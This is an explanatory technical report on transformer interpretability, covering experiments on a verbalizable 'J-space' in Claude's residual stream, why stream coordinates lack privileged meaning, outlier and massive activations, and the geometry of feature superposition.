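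The researchers then asked the model to choose something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. If it was about to say "Soccer", they could swap in "Rugby" using either part of the vectors. They ran a similar test on two-step questions, using vectors for the unspoken step. The J-space contained 10–15% of the variance of those vectors.

| What the researchers swapped | New item among the top five outputs | Matching answer to a two-step question ranked first |
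|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space has an advantage in the first test partly because the J-lens selects directions for their effect on the output. The researchers also made all the swaps in that test the same size. The J-space part has 6–7% of the variance and so only about a quarter of the vector's length, which means that equal swaps enlarged it almost fourfold relative to the remainder. The test therefore shows that the J-space part has more effect for its size, but not how much each part contributes in a normal run.

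The two-step questions are more convincing, because the swapped concept differs from the answer. In the last row, the researchers kept later layers from writing the new concept into the J-space, and the remainder had almost no effect. The remainder therefore seems to influence these answers mainly by changing the J-space. Part of the reason may be that the MLPs in the middle layers amplify J-lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones.

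### What still works without the J-space?

The researchers also removed J-space content. At every position, across a range of layers, they found the ten most active J-lens directions and set the stream's component along each to zero. They left the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens unchanged, so that the removal wouldn't simply block the answer.

At most positions in ordinary text, the removal affected the next-token prediction much less than it did in two-step questions. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment, judge whether a sentence was grammatical, find the odd one out in a group, pick answers out of a passage and answer multiple-choice knowledge questions about as well as before. But its accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero when the removal covered the widest range of layers. Its translations, summaries, analogies, simple ciphers,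 trivia answers and sonnets also became much worse, falling well below what an intact Haiku 4.5 could do. Maths problems suffered less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results from the text.

The researchers interpret this as a difference between automatic processing and flexible reasoning. The trivia result doesn't fully fit that interpretation, because multiple-choice questions also test factual knowledge. But multiple-choice questions list the possible answers, while trivia questions require the model to produce one. Many of the tasks on which performance fell also require an output of several words. The researchers spared only likely next tokens, so they may have removed words that the model needed a little later.

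Swaps provide a cleaner comparison because different tasks can use the same information. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model answered "French" when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish text. Results were similar for all eight passages.

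Line lengths gave the same pattern. When the model continued a text with fixed-width lines, it broke each line in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties left the line breaks unchanged. When the researchers asked for the line length, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

The other 90% or so of the variance therefore contains much of what the model needs to continue a text, such as the text's language, grammar and layout. The probe for tense in the table above worked with the J-space part removed, and the J-lens ranked the word "past" very low. The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite stream vectors as sums of a few learned directions. Most of these directions lay outside the J-space, and many of those tracked details of form, such as the first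 digit of a page range in a citation.

Some of the remainder may still be abstract content that the J-lens can't identify, because it has directions only for single tokens. When the unspoken step in a question was "photosynthesis", which takes several tokens, the J-lens showed at best the fragment "phot".

### Could a simpler explanation be enough?

Anthropic invited outside experts to review the study and published their reviews in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In one review, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, considers whether the swaps could change answers even if the model doesn't reason in steps.

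Nanda's example is a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne. If the model reasons in steps, it first finds "France" and then uses it to find "Paris". Swapping "France" for "China" should then produce "Beijing". But there are two other ways such a swap might work:

- The direction for "Paris" might be roughly the sum of a direction for "French" and one for "capital city". The model could find both at the same time and add them, without ever using France as a step.
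- The directions for "France" and "Paris" might simply be similar, so that swapping the country also partly swaps the city.

Under either explanation, swapping the answer directly should work about as well as swapping the country, and at the same layers. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept worked much better in the middle layers and took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer. Nanda's review therefore considers both unlikely.

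Nanda finds some of the other results even harder to explain away, including the rhyme and the arithmetic. Another comes from a game in which the model had to repeat or switch its last choice, A or B, depending on whether the outcome had made it "happy" or "sad". At the full stop that ended the prompt, the J-lens showed words like "repeat" or "switch", even though the next token had to be A or B. Swapping these words reversed the model's choice.

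The evidence from other models is weaker. Nanda and two junior researchers repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. They reproduced the results for translation and for spotting typos, and found a weak effect when they swapped the item the model was about to name. But on two-step questions, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, which is consistent with the simpler explanations. They did not reproduce the rhyme and arithmetic results.

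Nanda suspects that the two-step questions were too easy and included too many pairs like France and Paris, and that the other failures came from mistakes in the replication or from Qwen being a weaker model. That may be right, but the simpler explanations could still be true of Qwen. The best evidence that a model stores an unspoken step and then uses it comes from Claude.

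## Why does no single coordinate stand for one thing?

In trained models, a typical coordinate of the residual stream is polysemantic, meaning it responds to many unrelated features. In principle, a coordinate could track only one feature, such as the past tense or jazz. One possible cause of polysemanticity is that the model represents more features than it has dimensions. But coordinates would be polysemantic even if there were enough dimensions for every feature, because the standard architecture doesn't favor aligning features with coordinates.

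### The rotation argument

A rotation turns all vectors together, so their coordinates change while their lengths and the angles between them stay the same. Suppose you apply a rotation R to the residual stream of a trained model. Leaving normalisation aside for now, you can adjust the weights so that the output doesn't change:

1. Rotate every embedding. The stream now starts at Rh_0 instead of h_0.
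2. Rotate every direction that a component reads along. A dot product depends only on the lengths of two vectors and the angle between them, so (Rk) · (Rh) = k · h. All queries, keys, values and neuron activations are the same as before.
3. Rotate every direction that a component writes along. Each component now adds Rv where it used to add v. A sum of rotated vectors equals the rotated sum, so the stream after layer l is Rh_l.
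4. Rotate the columns of the unembedding matrix. Every logit is then the same as before, for the same reason as in step 2.

Every matrix that writes to the stream also rotates its output, and every matrix that reads from the stream first undoes that rotation.

The two models have different weights and stream vectors, but they compute the same probabilities for every text. If the first has a coordinate for jazz, the second may spread jazz over all its coordinates. Both models have the same loss, so the loss doesn't favor either one.

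Features are also far more likely to be spread across many coordinates than aligned with one by chance. Training starts from random weights, and a random direction in 768 dimensions typically has about 1/√768, or 3.6%, of its length along any one coordinate. A feature with a strength of 10 then changes each coordinate by about 0.36. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) says that the stream should therefore have no privileged basis, meaning that no set of axes should differ in any important way from the others.

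The argument doesn't apply to the hidden neurons of an MLP, because each applies a nonlinear function to its own input. If two neurons replace negative numbers with zero, (1, −1) becomes (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the neurons leave unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). MLP neurons therefore have a privileged basis, although researchers disagree about how many of them represent a single feature.

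### Two features in two coordinates

Suppose the stream has two coordinates and the model represents two features, "jazz" with strength 3 and "past tense" with strength 1. If each feature has its own axis, the stream vector is (3, 1). Rotating it by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 2.83). The feature directions rotate too, from (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71).

Each coordinate now depends on both features, as other strengths show:

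| Jazz | Past tense | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0 | 2 | −1.41 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |

You can't tell from a second coordinate of 1.41 alone whether the text is about jazz, in the past tense, or a little of both. But the dot product of the whole vector with each rotated feature direction still gives that feature's exact strength. For the first row, the strengths are 0.71 × 1.41 + 0.71 × 2.83 = 3 and −0.71 × 1.41 + 0.71 × 2.83 = 1, apart from rounding.

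This example has two features and two dimensions, and the feature directions are perpendicular, so each feature can be read without interference from the other. Both coordinates are still polysemantic. The same would be true of a model with 768 features and 768 coordinates if its feature directions were perpendicular but randomly oriented. A polysemantic coordinate is therefore not evidence that the model has more features than dimensions.

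This is also why researchers have to learn the directions of features from data. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) motivates such methods by noting that features have no reason to align with the stream's coordinates.

### Does normalisation break the argument?

RMSNorm divides the stream vector by its root mean square, which is its length divided by √d. A rotation doesn't change the length, so rotating before normalising gives the same result as rotating after. In the example, the root mean square is 2.24 for both (3, 1) and (1.41, 2.83).

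RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain, which does depend on the axes. But the next step is always a set of dot products, so the weights of that step can absorb the gains. If the gains are (2, 1) and a component reads along (0.6, 0.8), it computes 0.6 × 2 × x_1 + 0.8 × 1 × x_2. It would get the same number without gains by reading along (1.2, 0.8). After rewriting the whole model in this way, you can rotate it freely. (This doesn't work for models that also apply per-coordinate gains to a layer's output just before adding it to the stream, because later components read only the total.)

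LayerNorm is different because it subtracts the mean of the coordinates. This turns (3, 1) into (1, −1), which has length 1.41, and the rotated copy (1.41, 2.83) into (−0.71, 0.71), which has length 1. These lengths differ, so the second result isn't a rotation of the first. Subtracting the mean removes whatever lies along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), so no component can read anything there. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that LayerNorm distinguishes this direction from the others. The direction is spread evenly over all coordinates, so singling it out doesn't give any one coordinate a meaning.

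*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024) avoids this exception by subtracting the mean from everything the model writes to the stream, including the embeddings. The stream then always has a mean of zero, so LayerNorm gives the same result as RMSNorm.

### Rotating real models

Ashkboos and colleagues proved that rotating an RMSNorm model in this way leaves its output unchanged, and they used the result to compress Llama 2, OPT and Phi-2 models. They rotated the stream so that its new axes pointed along the directions in which the vectors varied most. They then deleted the axes with the least variation and the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices. Llama 2 70B kept 99% of its benchmark performance after losing up to 25% of its parameters.

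*QuaRot* (2024) rotates Llama 2 models so that they can run with 4-bit numbers, which have 16 possible values. If one coordinate is 100 and the others are around 1, 16 evenly spaced values from −100 to 100 are about 13 apart, too far apart to distinguish the small coordinates. A suitable rotation spreads the 100 over 768 coordinates and changes each by about 3.6.

Elhage and colleagues applied a random rotation to a model with 200 million parameters. The loss was about 3.02 before the rotation and changed only slightly, presumably from rounding error.

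### Why are some coordinates so large?

Training can produce special coordinates even though a model doesn't need them. In the same 200-million-parameter model, Elhage and colleagues looked for extreme values, above 6 or below −6, across about 131,000 tokens. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates had such values.

They measured the effect with kurtosis, which is high when a few values are much larger than the rest:

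kurtosis = average of (x − mean)⁴ / (average of (x − mean)²)²

If features lie along random directions, the coordinates of a stream vector should be roughly normally distributed, which would give them a kurtosis of about 3. By contrast, a vector with one coordinate of 100 and 767 coordinates of 1 or −1 has a kurtosis of about 660. In the trained model, the kurtosis was far above 3, and after a random rotation it was almost exactly 3, so the model's original axes differ from random ones.

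The researchers then tested possible causes:

| What they changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Trained with RMSNorm and a single gain for all coordinates | Outliers at least as strong |
| Rotated the trained model | Almost no change in loss |
| Trained with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers | Kurtosis of 3 in the stream, but still high in the axes that the layers use |
| Trained with a different rotation for every read and write | Kurtosis of 3 in the stream, only slightly raised in the layers' axes |

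The first result rules out LayerNorm as the cause, at least in this model. The others make rounding errors an unlikely explanation, since the models performed equally well with all these rotations. The last two also suggest that the large coordinates arise when many layers share the same axes. The remaining possible cause was Adam, the optimiser that adjusted the weights during training.

Gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam also divides each weight's change by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients usually are. If two weights have constant gradients of 3 and 1, SGD's steps are in the ratio 3 to 1, while Adam's are equal, (1, 1). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the gradients become 1.41 and 2.83. SGD still makes the same update, written in the new coordinates. Adam again takes steps of (1, 1), but in the original axes that is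 (1.41, 0), which changes only the first weight. Adam's path through training therefore depends on the choice of axes, unlike SGD's.

Elhage and colleagues did not test Adam directly, but Caples and Neuhaus did in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream* (2024). They trained a 12-million-parameter model on children's stories. With Adam, the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100. With SGD and momentum, it stayed near zero, though training took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence that Adam can cause the effect, but the model was very small.

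Other parts of a model can cause it too. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, developed OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients at random, applies Adam's scaling and rotates the result back. They tested it on GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters. All the models in this table use a modified attention softmax that lets a head attend to nothing:

| Optimiser | Normalisation gains | Kurtosis |
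|---|---|---|
| Adam | One for all coordinates | 140 |
| RMSProp, which scales updates like Adam | One for all coordinates | 71 |
| SGD with momentum | One for all coordinates | 5 |
| OrthoAdam | One for all coordinates | 3 |
| OrthoAdam | One per coordinate | 381 |

In the last row, the large coordinates return even though the optimiser no longer favours any axes. The normalisation gains don't restrict what the model can compute, since the next weights could absorb them, but they affect how it learns. A small change to one coordinate's gain alters that coordinate's effect on every component that reads the normalised vector.

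### Training runs without outliers

In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) removed several causes of outliers at once. They replaced Adam with Muon, an optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole, and used a single gain in each normalisation step. They kept Adam for the embeddings, where Muon requires a lot of computation, but added a learned matrix next to them that can spread large values over many coordinates.

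In models with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam and the standard design. Muon alone reduced it only to 1,575. Combining Muon with one of the other two changes reduced it to 67 or 703, depending on which one. All three changes together reduced it to 0.04, and that model's average benchmark score was 41.4, compared with 41.5 for the standard model.

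The full method also prevented outliers in a trillion-token training run, though it took about 2% more training time. Running with 4-bit numbers, the resulting model scored 35.7, compared with 26.5 for a model trained with Adam. Training can therefore avoid large coordinates at this model size with almost no loss of performance. The researchers had not tried larger models.

### Coordinates that favour common words

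Some of the large coordinates do have an identifiable effect. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied the last layer of eight models on 50,000 passages from Wikipedia. They call a coordinate an outlier dimension if, in at least half of the passages, its size is among the top 1% of all values in the layer. They then set these coordinates to zero and measured how often the model still predicted the right token:

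| Model | Outlier coordinates | Normal accuracy | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 of 5,120 | 43.0% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 of 4,096 | 49.2% | 41.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 38 of 5,120 | 49.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 of 3,584 | 48.4% | 48.0% |
| OPT 13B | 4 of 5,120 | 42.7% | 42.5% |

Removing the same number of randomly chosen coordinates changed accuracy by no more than 0.1 points. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the outlier coordinates are much larger, so removing them changes the vector far more. The model's predictions give a better clue to their role. Without its outlier coordinates, Pythia 12B predicted 11,116 different tokens across the passages, up from 7,504. With only those coordinates, it predicted 195 different tokens, and chose "the" about 30% of the time.

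The outlier coordinates seem to add a constant amount to the logits of common tokens. In passages where Pythia predicted "States", they raised the logit of "the" by about 5, as much as in passages where it predicted "the". The other coordinates favoured "States" enough to outweigh this.

This is probably the closest a coordinate comes to having its own function, but a group of coordinates shares that function. The pattern appeared in five of the eight models. In Gemma and OPT, the outlier coordinates had almost no net effect on the tokens they seemed to promote. Most of the last layer's outlier coordinates are of ordinary size in earlier layers, so a coordinate's role can change with depth.

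### Massive activations at the first token

Massive activations are more extreme and much rarer than outlier dimensions. They are values about 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical size that occur in a few coordinates, mostly at the first token of a text or at punctuation marks. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) lists these coordinates as 138, 378 and 447 in GPT-2, and 130, 357 and 966 in a Pythia model.

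They occur together with attention sinks. A head's attention weights must sum to one, even if no token is relevant, and many heads therefore put most of their weight on the first token, whatever it is. The first token suits this role because every later position can attend to it.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced how the large values help in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. One or two early layers write them, and *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also found that they appear abruptly within a single layer. They stay in the stream through the middle layers until late layers add roughly the same values with the opposite sign. While they are present, normalisation divides the whole vector by a number that depends almost entirely on them, so everything else at that position shrinks to nearly zero. For example, (3000, 1500, 2, −1) and (3000, 1500, −4, 3) become almost identical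 after normalisation. The first token therefore gives nearly the same key in every text, which makes it easy for heads to learn to send unneeded attention there.

When Sun and colleagues put each token in the vocabulary first, more than 98% of tokens produced massive activations in every model they tested. The first position can attend only to itself, so attention there applies the same linear map in every text. This map moves nearly any token towards the direction that triggers massive activations.

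A massive activation doesn't give its coordinate number any meaning, however. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three versions of Pythia 410M that differed in their random seed. These were the three largest coordinates at the position that attracts the surplus attention:

| Version | Largest coordinates |
|---|---|
| Default | 357, 130, 966 |
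| Seed 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Seed 2 | 424, 584, 216 |

The three versions share none of these coordinates. In the default version, they were already the three largest after about 4,000 of 143,000 training steps, and they stayed the same across unrelated texts. These coordinates apparently become the largest by chance early in training and then remain so.

The study also partly explains why the largest coordinates persist. Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at every training step. In Pythia 410M, the raw gradients that maintain these coordinates were about 100 times too weak to offset this shrinkage, but Adam's scaling made them strong enough.

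Massive activations aren't necessary for attention sinks. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different kinds of normalisation (lower perplexity is better, and the sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are):

| Normalisation | Largest value | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,818 | 46% | 10.1 |
| Standard, plus each block's output | 520 | 45% | 9.8 |
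| Queries, keys and each block's output | 92 | 42% | 10.0 |
| None, with a function that limits each coordinate separately | 153 | 61% | 10.0 |

The model in the last row treats each coordinate separately by design, so the rotation argument doesn't apply to it. But it has no massive activations, so a privileged basis is evidently not enough to produce them. Park and colleagues also found attention sinks in their model without outliers.

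Kaul and colleagues' results help to separate the two kinds of large values. They trained four versions of a GPT-2-style model and measured kurtosis at the first token and at all others:

| Optimiser | Softmax | First token | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Ordinary | 515 | 142 |
| Adam | Can attend to nothing | 175 | 144 |
| OrthoAdam | Ordinary | 446 | 20 |
| OrthoAdam | Can attend to nothing | 10 | 7 |

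Switching to OrthoAdam removes most of the effect at ordinary tokens, but removing it at the first token also requires changing the softmax. This is unexpected under the rotation argument. An attention head could send surplus attention to a large vector pointing in any direction, so it isn't clear why the first token's vector still lies along a few axes when the model uses OrthoAdam with the ordinary softmax.

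### Channels between heads

The rotation argument removes a reason to expect meaningful coordinates, but it isn't evidence against meaningful subspaces. A subspace is the set of all vectors you can build from a given set of directions. If a model reserves a 32-dimensional subspace for position, it still has one after a rotation, although the subspace may now involve every coordinate.

Attention heads divide the stream in this way to some extent, since a head in GPT-2 small can write to only 64 of the 768 dimensions. The composition score is a common measure of how strongly a later head reads what an earlier one writes:

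score = ‖W_1 W_2‖ / (‖W_1‖ × ‖W_2‖)

W_1 describes what the first head writes, W_2 describes what the second head reads, and ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of a matrix W. The score is zero if the second head can't read anything the first writes.

*Talking Heads* (2024) found cases where one or two dimensions carry the signal between two attention heads. In one case, the signal affected which positions the later head attended to, through its queries, and in another it affected what the head copied, through its values. Intervening in these few dimensions changed the later head's behaviour. The same approach failed for a signal that works through keys. The study examined only one case of each type, so it shows that narrow channels exist but not that most communication between heads uses them.

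*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) maps which components write to and read from which subspaces, and compares these subspaces to radio frequencies. GPT-2 small has 144 heads that can each write to 64 dimensions. That adds up to 9,216 dimensions, 12 times the width of the stream, so many heads must share dimensions even before counting the MLPs.

### A subspace for position

Position is a good candidate for a subspace of its own, because many heads need it regardless of what the text is about. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) splits each stream vector into four parts:

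stream vector = overall average + effect of position + effect of the text + remainder

The effect of a position is the average vector at that position across many texts, minus the overall average. The effect of a text is the average vector across all positions in that text, minus the overall average. The remainder contains whatever depends on both, such as the meaning of a particular word in its context. Any set of vectors can be split this way, so the split alone doesn't show that position and text use different directions.

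*The Double Helix inside the NLP Transformer* (2023) found that information about position was confined to 3 of the 128 dimensions of a small transformer after the encoding stage. The model was not a decoder-only language model, so such a clean division may not occur in those models.

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) instead lets an algorithm find the subspaces and then examines what each contains. For one layer, the results included the following:

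| Apparent content | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Nearby text | Five subspaces, 32 to 128 each |
| Topic or main subject | 64 |
| A token to copy from earlier in the text | 64 |
| Position | 32 |
| No clear interpretation | Four subspaces, 32 each |

The subspace for copying also held the starting year when a prompt required the model to complete a range of years. Four prompts with the same starting year, "79", still had noticeably different vectors there, so the subspace also contained some other context. Information about nearby text was spread across several subspaces, which held slightly different details. The subspaces therefore do separate kinds of information, but imperfectly, and part of the division has no known meaning.

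### Directions the unembedding barely reads

The unembedding matrix creates another division, because some directions affect the logits much more than others. Singular value decomposition finds d perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value, which measures how strongly that direction affects the logits. If two directions have singular values of 10 and 0.1, a vector along the first changes the logits 100 times as much overall as an equally long vector along the second.

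In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) calls the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values "dark" (256 of 5,120 in Llama 2 13B). A model could store information in these directions for later positions without disturbing the current prediction. They turned out to serve mainly attention sinks, although Cancedda had expected to find long-range features of the text there.

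In Llama 2 13B, the MLP in the fourth layer writes a very long vector at the first token, almost entirely along dark directions. The vector stays there until the last few layers erase it. Sun and colleagues identified the same MLP as the source of this model's massive activations, so both studies are probably describing the same vector. If so, the unembedding must respond weakly to the few coordinates where the massive activations lie.

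Removing the dark directions from the stream after this layer greatly increased the loss. To find out which positions were responsible, Cancedda swapped the dark parts of the stream between the same positions in different texts. Every text starts with the same marker token, so the swap changed every position except the first. The swap had no special effect on the loss, but removing the dark directions at the first token alone was enough to cause the large increase.

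The model could do without many other directions as long as the dark ones were left intact. Removing, after layer 13, the 25% of directions with the next-smallest singular values raised the loss from 2.47 to 2.74. This moderate increase, equal to about 31% higher perplexity, means these directions still carry some useful information.

The 5% boundary is a choice, although the singular values do fall sharply near the end of the list. From about layer 14, the dark part of the stream also made up a larger share of the vector at tokens other than the first that attract a lot of attention. Those vectors pointed in different directions from the first token's, and Cancedda couldn't determine whether they serve the same purpose. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) uses a similar decomposition to separate parts of text embeddings. In practice, a very large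 vector can stay in the stream for most of the model's layers and hardly appear in the logit lens readout.

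## How can the stream hold more features than it has dimensions?

A model can store more features than its stream has dimensions if the features' directions are only nearly perpendicular. In this arrangement, called superposition, reading one feature also picks up a little of the others, so superposition works only if few features are active at once. Exactly perpendicular directions don't interfere in this way, even when a rotation spreads each one over many coordinates.

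### How many directions fit?

The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which equals their dot product because directions have length one. For two random directions in d dimensions, the cosine is zero on average and typically about 1/√d in size. With d = 4,096, that is about 0.016, so the angle is usually within a degree or two of 90 degrees.

Larger cosines are rare. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use a standard bound for vectors whose entries are randomly 1/√d or −1/√d:

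probability that a cosine is larger than ε (in either direction) ≤ 2 × exp(−dε²/2)

Among m directions there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs over the limit is less than m² × exp(−dε²/2). If m is no larger than exp(dε²/4), this expected number is below 1, so at least one choice of directions has no pair over the limit. The formula gives these numbers of directions:

| Largest cosine allowed | d = 768 | d = 4,096 |
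|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 28,000 |
| 0.2 | 2,200 | 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| 0.3 | 32 million | 10⁴⁰ |

At least this many directions fit, and the true maximum can be much higher. The 7 in the first row is too low, because 768 perpendicular directions exist.

Kainen and Kůrková discovered in 1993 that the number of almost perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the dimension, according to *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018). Papers on superposition often cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma for this result, but the lemma guarantees few directions at realistic widths. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) applied it directly to 768 dimensions with a largest cosine of 1/3 and got only 13 directions, while the formula above guarantees about 1.8 billion. The lemma guarantees fewer because it proves something stronger, that a projection roughly preserves the distances within any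 set of points.

### What overlap does to a reading

Suppose every active feature adds its direction w to the stream, multiplied by its strength x. Reading along the direction of feature i then gives

w_i · h = x_i + sum over the other active features j of x_j × (w_i · w_j)

When one feature is read from the stream, the interference is the sum of the other active features' contributions to that reading. If k other features are active with strength 1 and their directions are random, these contributions have random signs and partly cancel, so the interference is typically about √(k/d), where d is the number of dimensions. With k = 25 and d = 4,096, it is about 0.08, compared with a signal of 1.

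Now suppose a model stores a million features and treats a feature as present if its reading is above 0.5. If the interference is roughly normally distributed, we would expect this many false alarms:

| Active features | Typical interference | Inactive features that read above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.08 | 0.0001 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 690 |

The number of active features matters far more than the number stored. With 25 active, storing 100 million features instead of one million would raise the expected number of false alarms only to about 0.01. For comparison, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes sparse autoencoders trained on Claude 3 Sonnet with up to 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

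These estimates assume that directions are random and unrelated to which features occur together, which is probably not true of real features. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which may have similar directions because they often occur together. The overlap usually helps, since each feature strengthens the reading of the other, but in a text about Christmas in July it would wrongly strengthen the reading of "December".

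The estimates also describe typical combinations of features. In the worst case, 25 active features could all have a cosine of 0.1 with the same inactive feature, which would then read 2.5. The width that a model needs therefore depends on whether readings have to be right for typical combinations or for all of them:

| Readout | Combinations of k features that must work | Sufficient width, up to a constant |
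|---|---|---|
| One fixed direction per feature | A given one, with high probability | k log m |
| One fixed direction per feature | All | k² log m |
| A search for the sparsest explanation | All | k log(m/k) |

For a million features, 25 of them active, Vompa's formula gives a width of about 3,800 for a 99% chance that every reading has an error below 0.5. Garg and colleagues' construction, which keeps errors below 0.5 for every combination of 25 active features, needs about 138,000 dimensions. They also proved that no other choice of directions can do much better, because the required width must grow almost as fast as k². The search in the last row comes from compressed sensing, the mathematical study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. It needs less width, but a neuron or an attention head can't carry it out in a single step.

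Garg and colleagues also point out that a model can write a feature along one direction and read it along another. Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) to the stream and "happy" adds (0.6, 0.8). The cosine between these directions is 0.6, but reading along (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". To keep interference low, the reading vector for each feature must be nearly perpendicular to the directions along which the model writes the others. When features outnumber dimensions, no choice of reading vectors can remove all the interference.

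### A toy model that learns to overlap features

The geometry shows that superposition is possible, but not that training produces it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested this with a small network that compresses a list of feature strengths x into fewer dimensions and then tries to recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, although its length can vary. The network uses the same columns to write and to read. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a learned bias for each feature. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance I of each feature:

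loss = sum over inputs and features of I_i × (x_i − x′_i)²

Each feature is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. With five features of different importance and two dimensions, the network learned these arrangements:

| Sparsity | What the network learned |
|---|---|
| 0% | The two most important features get perpendicular directions, and the network drops the other three |
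| 80% | Four features form two pairs that point in opposite directions, and the network drops the fifth |
| 90% | All five features form a pentagon |

Without the ReLU, the network always keeps the two most important features and drops the rest. Elhage and colleagues explain this with a simplified loss for the linear case:

loss ≈ sum of I_i × (1 − |W_i|²)² + sum over pairs i ≠ j of I_j × (W_i · W_j)²

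Representing another feature reduces the first sum but adds overlaps to the second, and in a linear network the second sum always grows by at least as much as the first shrinks. With the ReLU, a negative overlap adds no error when only one feature is active, because the false reading is below zero and the ReLU sets it to zero.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The stream is h = x_1 − x_2, and the readouts are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). The readouts are correct unless both features are 1, in which case the features cancel and both readouts are 0. The expected squared error is therefore 2p². If the model instead stores one feature and always outputs 0 for the other, the expected squared error is p.

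Sharing the dimension gives a lower error whenever p is below one half. At p = 5%, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without, while at p = 80% it is 1.28 with sharing and 0.8 without. This advantage depends on the nonlinear readout, because the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

In larger versions of the toy model, features also formed triangles, tetrahedra and other regular shapes. The model gave features that tended to occur together perpendicular directions where possible, and gave features that never occurred together opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the regular shapes are partly peculiar to the toy model. Features in a real network vary in importance, frequency and co-occurrence, which would distort the shapes.

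### Five features in a pentagon

Number the corners of a regular pentagon from 1 to 5 and give each feature the direction from the centre to its corner. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.31. All other pairs are 144 degrees apart and have a cosine of −0.81. Suppose each readout has a bias of −0.31:

reading of feature i = ReLU(w_i · h − 0.31)

If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, it reads 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. The bias exactly cancels the interference of 0.31 at its two neighbours, and the ReLU removes the negative readings of the other two. Different combinations give these results:

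| Active features | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readout fails completely in the last row. Features 1 and 3 are active, but each reads 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, which the ReLU turns into zero. Feature 2 is inactive, but it lies between them and picks up 0.31 from each, so it reads 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31. A better readout couldn't fix this, because adding the directions of features 1 and 3 gives the same vector as feature 2 alone with strength 0.62.

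The pentagon therefore requires sparse features. If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active at once in only 2% of cases, compared with 81% if each is active half the time.

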